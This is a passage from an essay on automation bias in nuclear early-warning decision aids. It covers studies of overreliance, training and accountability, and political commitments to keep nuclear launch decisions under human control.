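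Separate data sources have the strongest record, since they helped to expose the false alarms in all three years. KGB headquarters lacked this protection in Operation RYAN because the officers who reported alarming signs all had the same instructions. But sources that look separate may share a weakness. Borning cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama, which burned through one tray of cables and disabled many of the backup safety systems at once.

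The need to save time also creates pressure to give up the second source. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that could launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. He argued that the missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command, and calculated that the risk of a random signal imitating the code was tiny. Borning replied that the calculation left out everything else that could go wrong. In particular, Soviet leaders would see 50 missiles coming and would not know they were unarmed.

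Adding a second person protects against overreliance less than adding a second instrument. If two people working independently each missed 41 per cent of the events that an aid failed to flag, both would miss only about 17 per cent of them. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Both crew members see the same screen with no alert, and each may assume that the other is checking the gauges. It might help to give one of them the raw data without the program's advice until the two compare conclusions.

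Telling users that a program has limits does little by itself. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid was fallible but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A specific warning at the moment of decision, such as "No rule covers a crisis in which the capital has been destroyed," is more promising. But the program can warn only about gaps that its builders anticipated or that it can detect from the inputs.

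The person receiving the warning must also know enough to act on it. Rasmussen, Pedersen and Grønberg (1986), in *Evaluation of the use of Advanced Information Technology (Expert Systems)*, studied aids for industrial emergencies such as chemical spills. They thought computers should handle only well-defined analysis, and only for users who could judge whether the data and the conditions for using it were sound. A president with no background in missile warning would not meet that standard, so the advice should reach the president through someone who does.

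Training can include deliberately wrong advice, so that users experience a failure before it matters. In the study of crews, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because users can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when the program fails to warn them. Trainers should therefore include cases in which the program misses an obvious danger, but also many in which it is right, or users may learn to ignore it.

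The exercises must run on separate equipment. The 1979 alarm came from simulated attack data on a live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that new procedures later prevented training tapes from running on the main system.

Some apparent overreliance is a reasonable response to a good system, and training won't remove it. Suppose the data contain a suspicious signal on one day in ten, and a program flags 94 per cent of those signals and never gives a false alarm. On a day when it flags nothing, the chance that it has missed a signal is 0.006 ÷ 0.906, or about 0.7 per cent. An analyst with other work will sensibly spend less time on that day's data. But if she stops looking altogether, nobody will find the 6 per cent of signals that the program misses.

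Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors, and that training and new procedures don't deal with all of them. The analyst's managers could change her task instead. If they asked a colleague to examine a random tenth of the days when the program raised no alert, without seeing its results, they could also estimate how much it was missing.

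Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and her colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, adding a signature line to a program's recommendation probably won't make an official examine it.

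### Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands

The broadest safeguard is a rule that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

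These are political statements, not treaties, and they provide no way to check whether a government is keeping them. Russia was not a party to them. A new American administration can also replace its predecessor's nuclear policy. In December 2024, Congress stated in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

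A promise of human control is worth having because it rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it restricts advice much less. Every decision aid among the expert systems in this field would have complied with it, and so would a system that gave a frightened president a wrong assessment and two minutes to act on it. The students in Skitka's study were also in full control when they followed most of the wrong instructions they received.

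Unlike the commitment by Biden and Xi, the 2022 commitments by the United States, Britain and France also cover actions that inform a decision. But having a person read a program's conclusion aloud at a briefing might satisfy them. A stronger rule would require someone to compare the conclusion with evidence the program had not processed, and would give that person the authority to stop the conclusion from being passed on.

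More time would help at least as much. Borning discusses a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, for a policy of "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before retaliating. A false alarm would become obvious long before anyone could act on it. But leaders and communications would have to survive the attack, and a government that doubted this might still want the option to fire early.

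A more modest rule, which would need no new equipment, is to label any assessment that came from a program. The label would state that origin, list the sources and the time of the latest data, and stay attached until the assessment reached the person making the decision. Without it, that person can mistake a tentative assessment from a program, passed on through several offices, for the considered view of the intelligence services.
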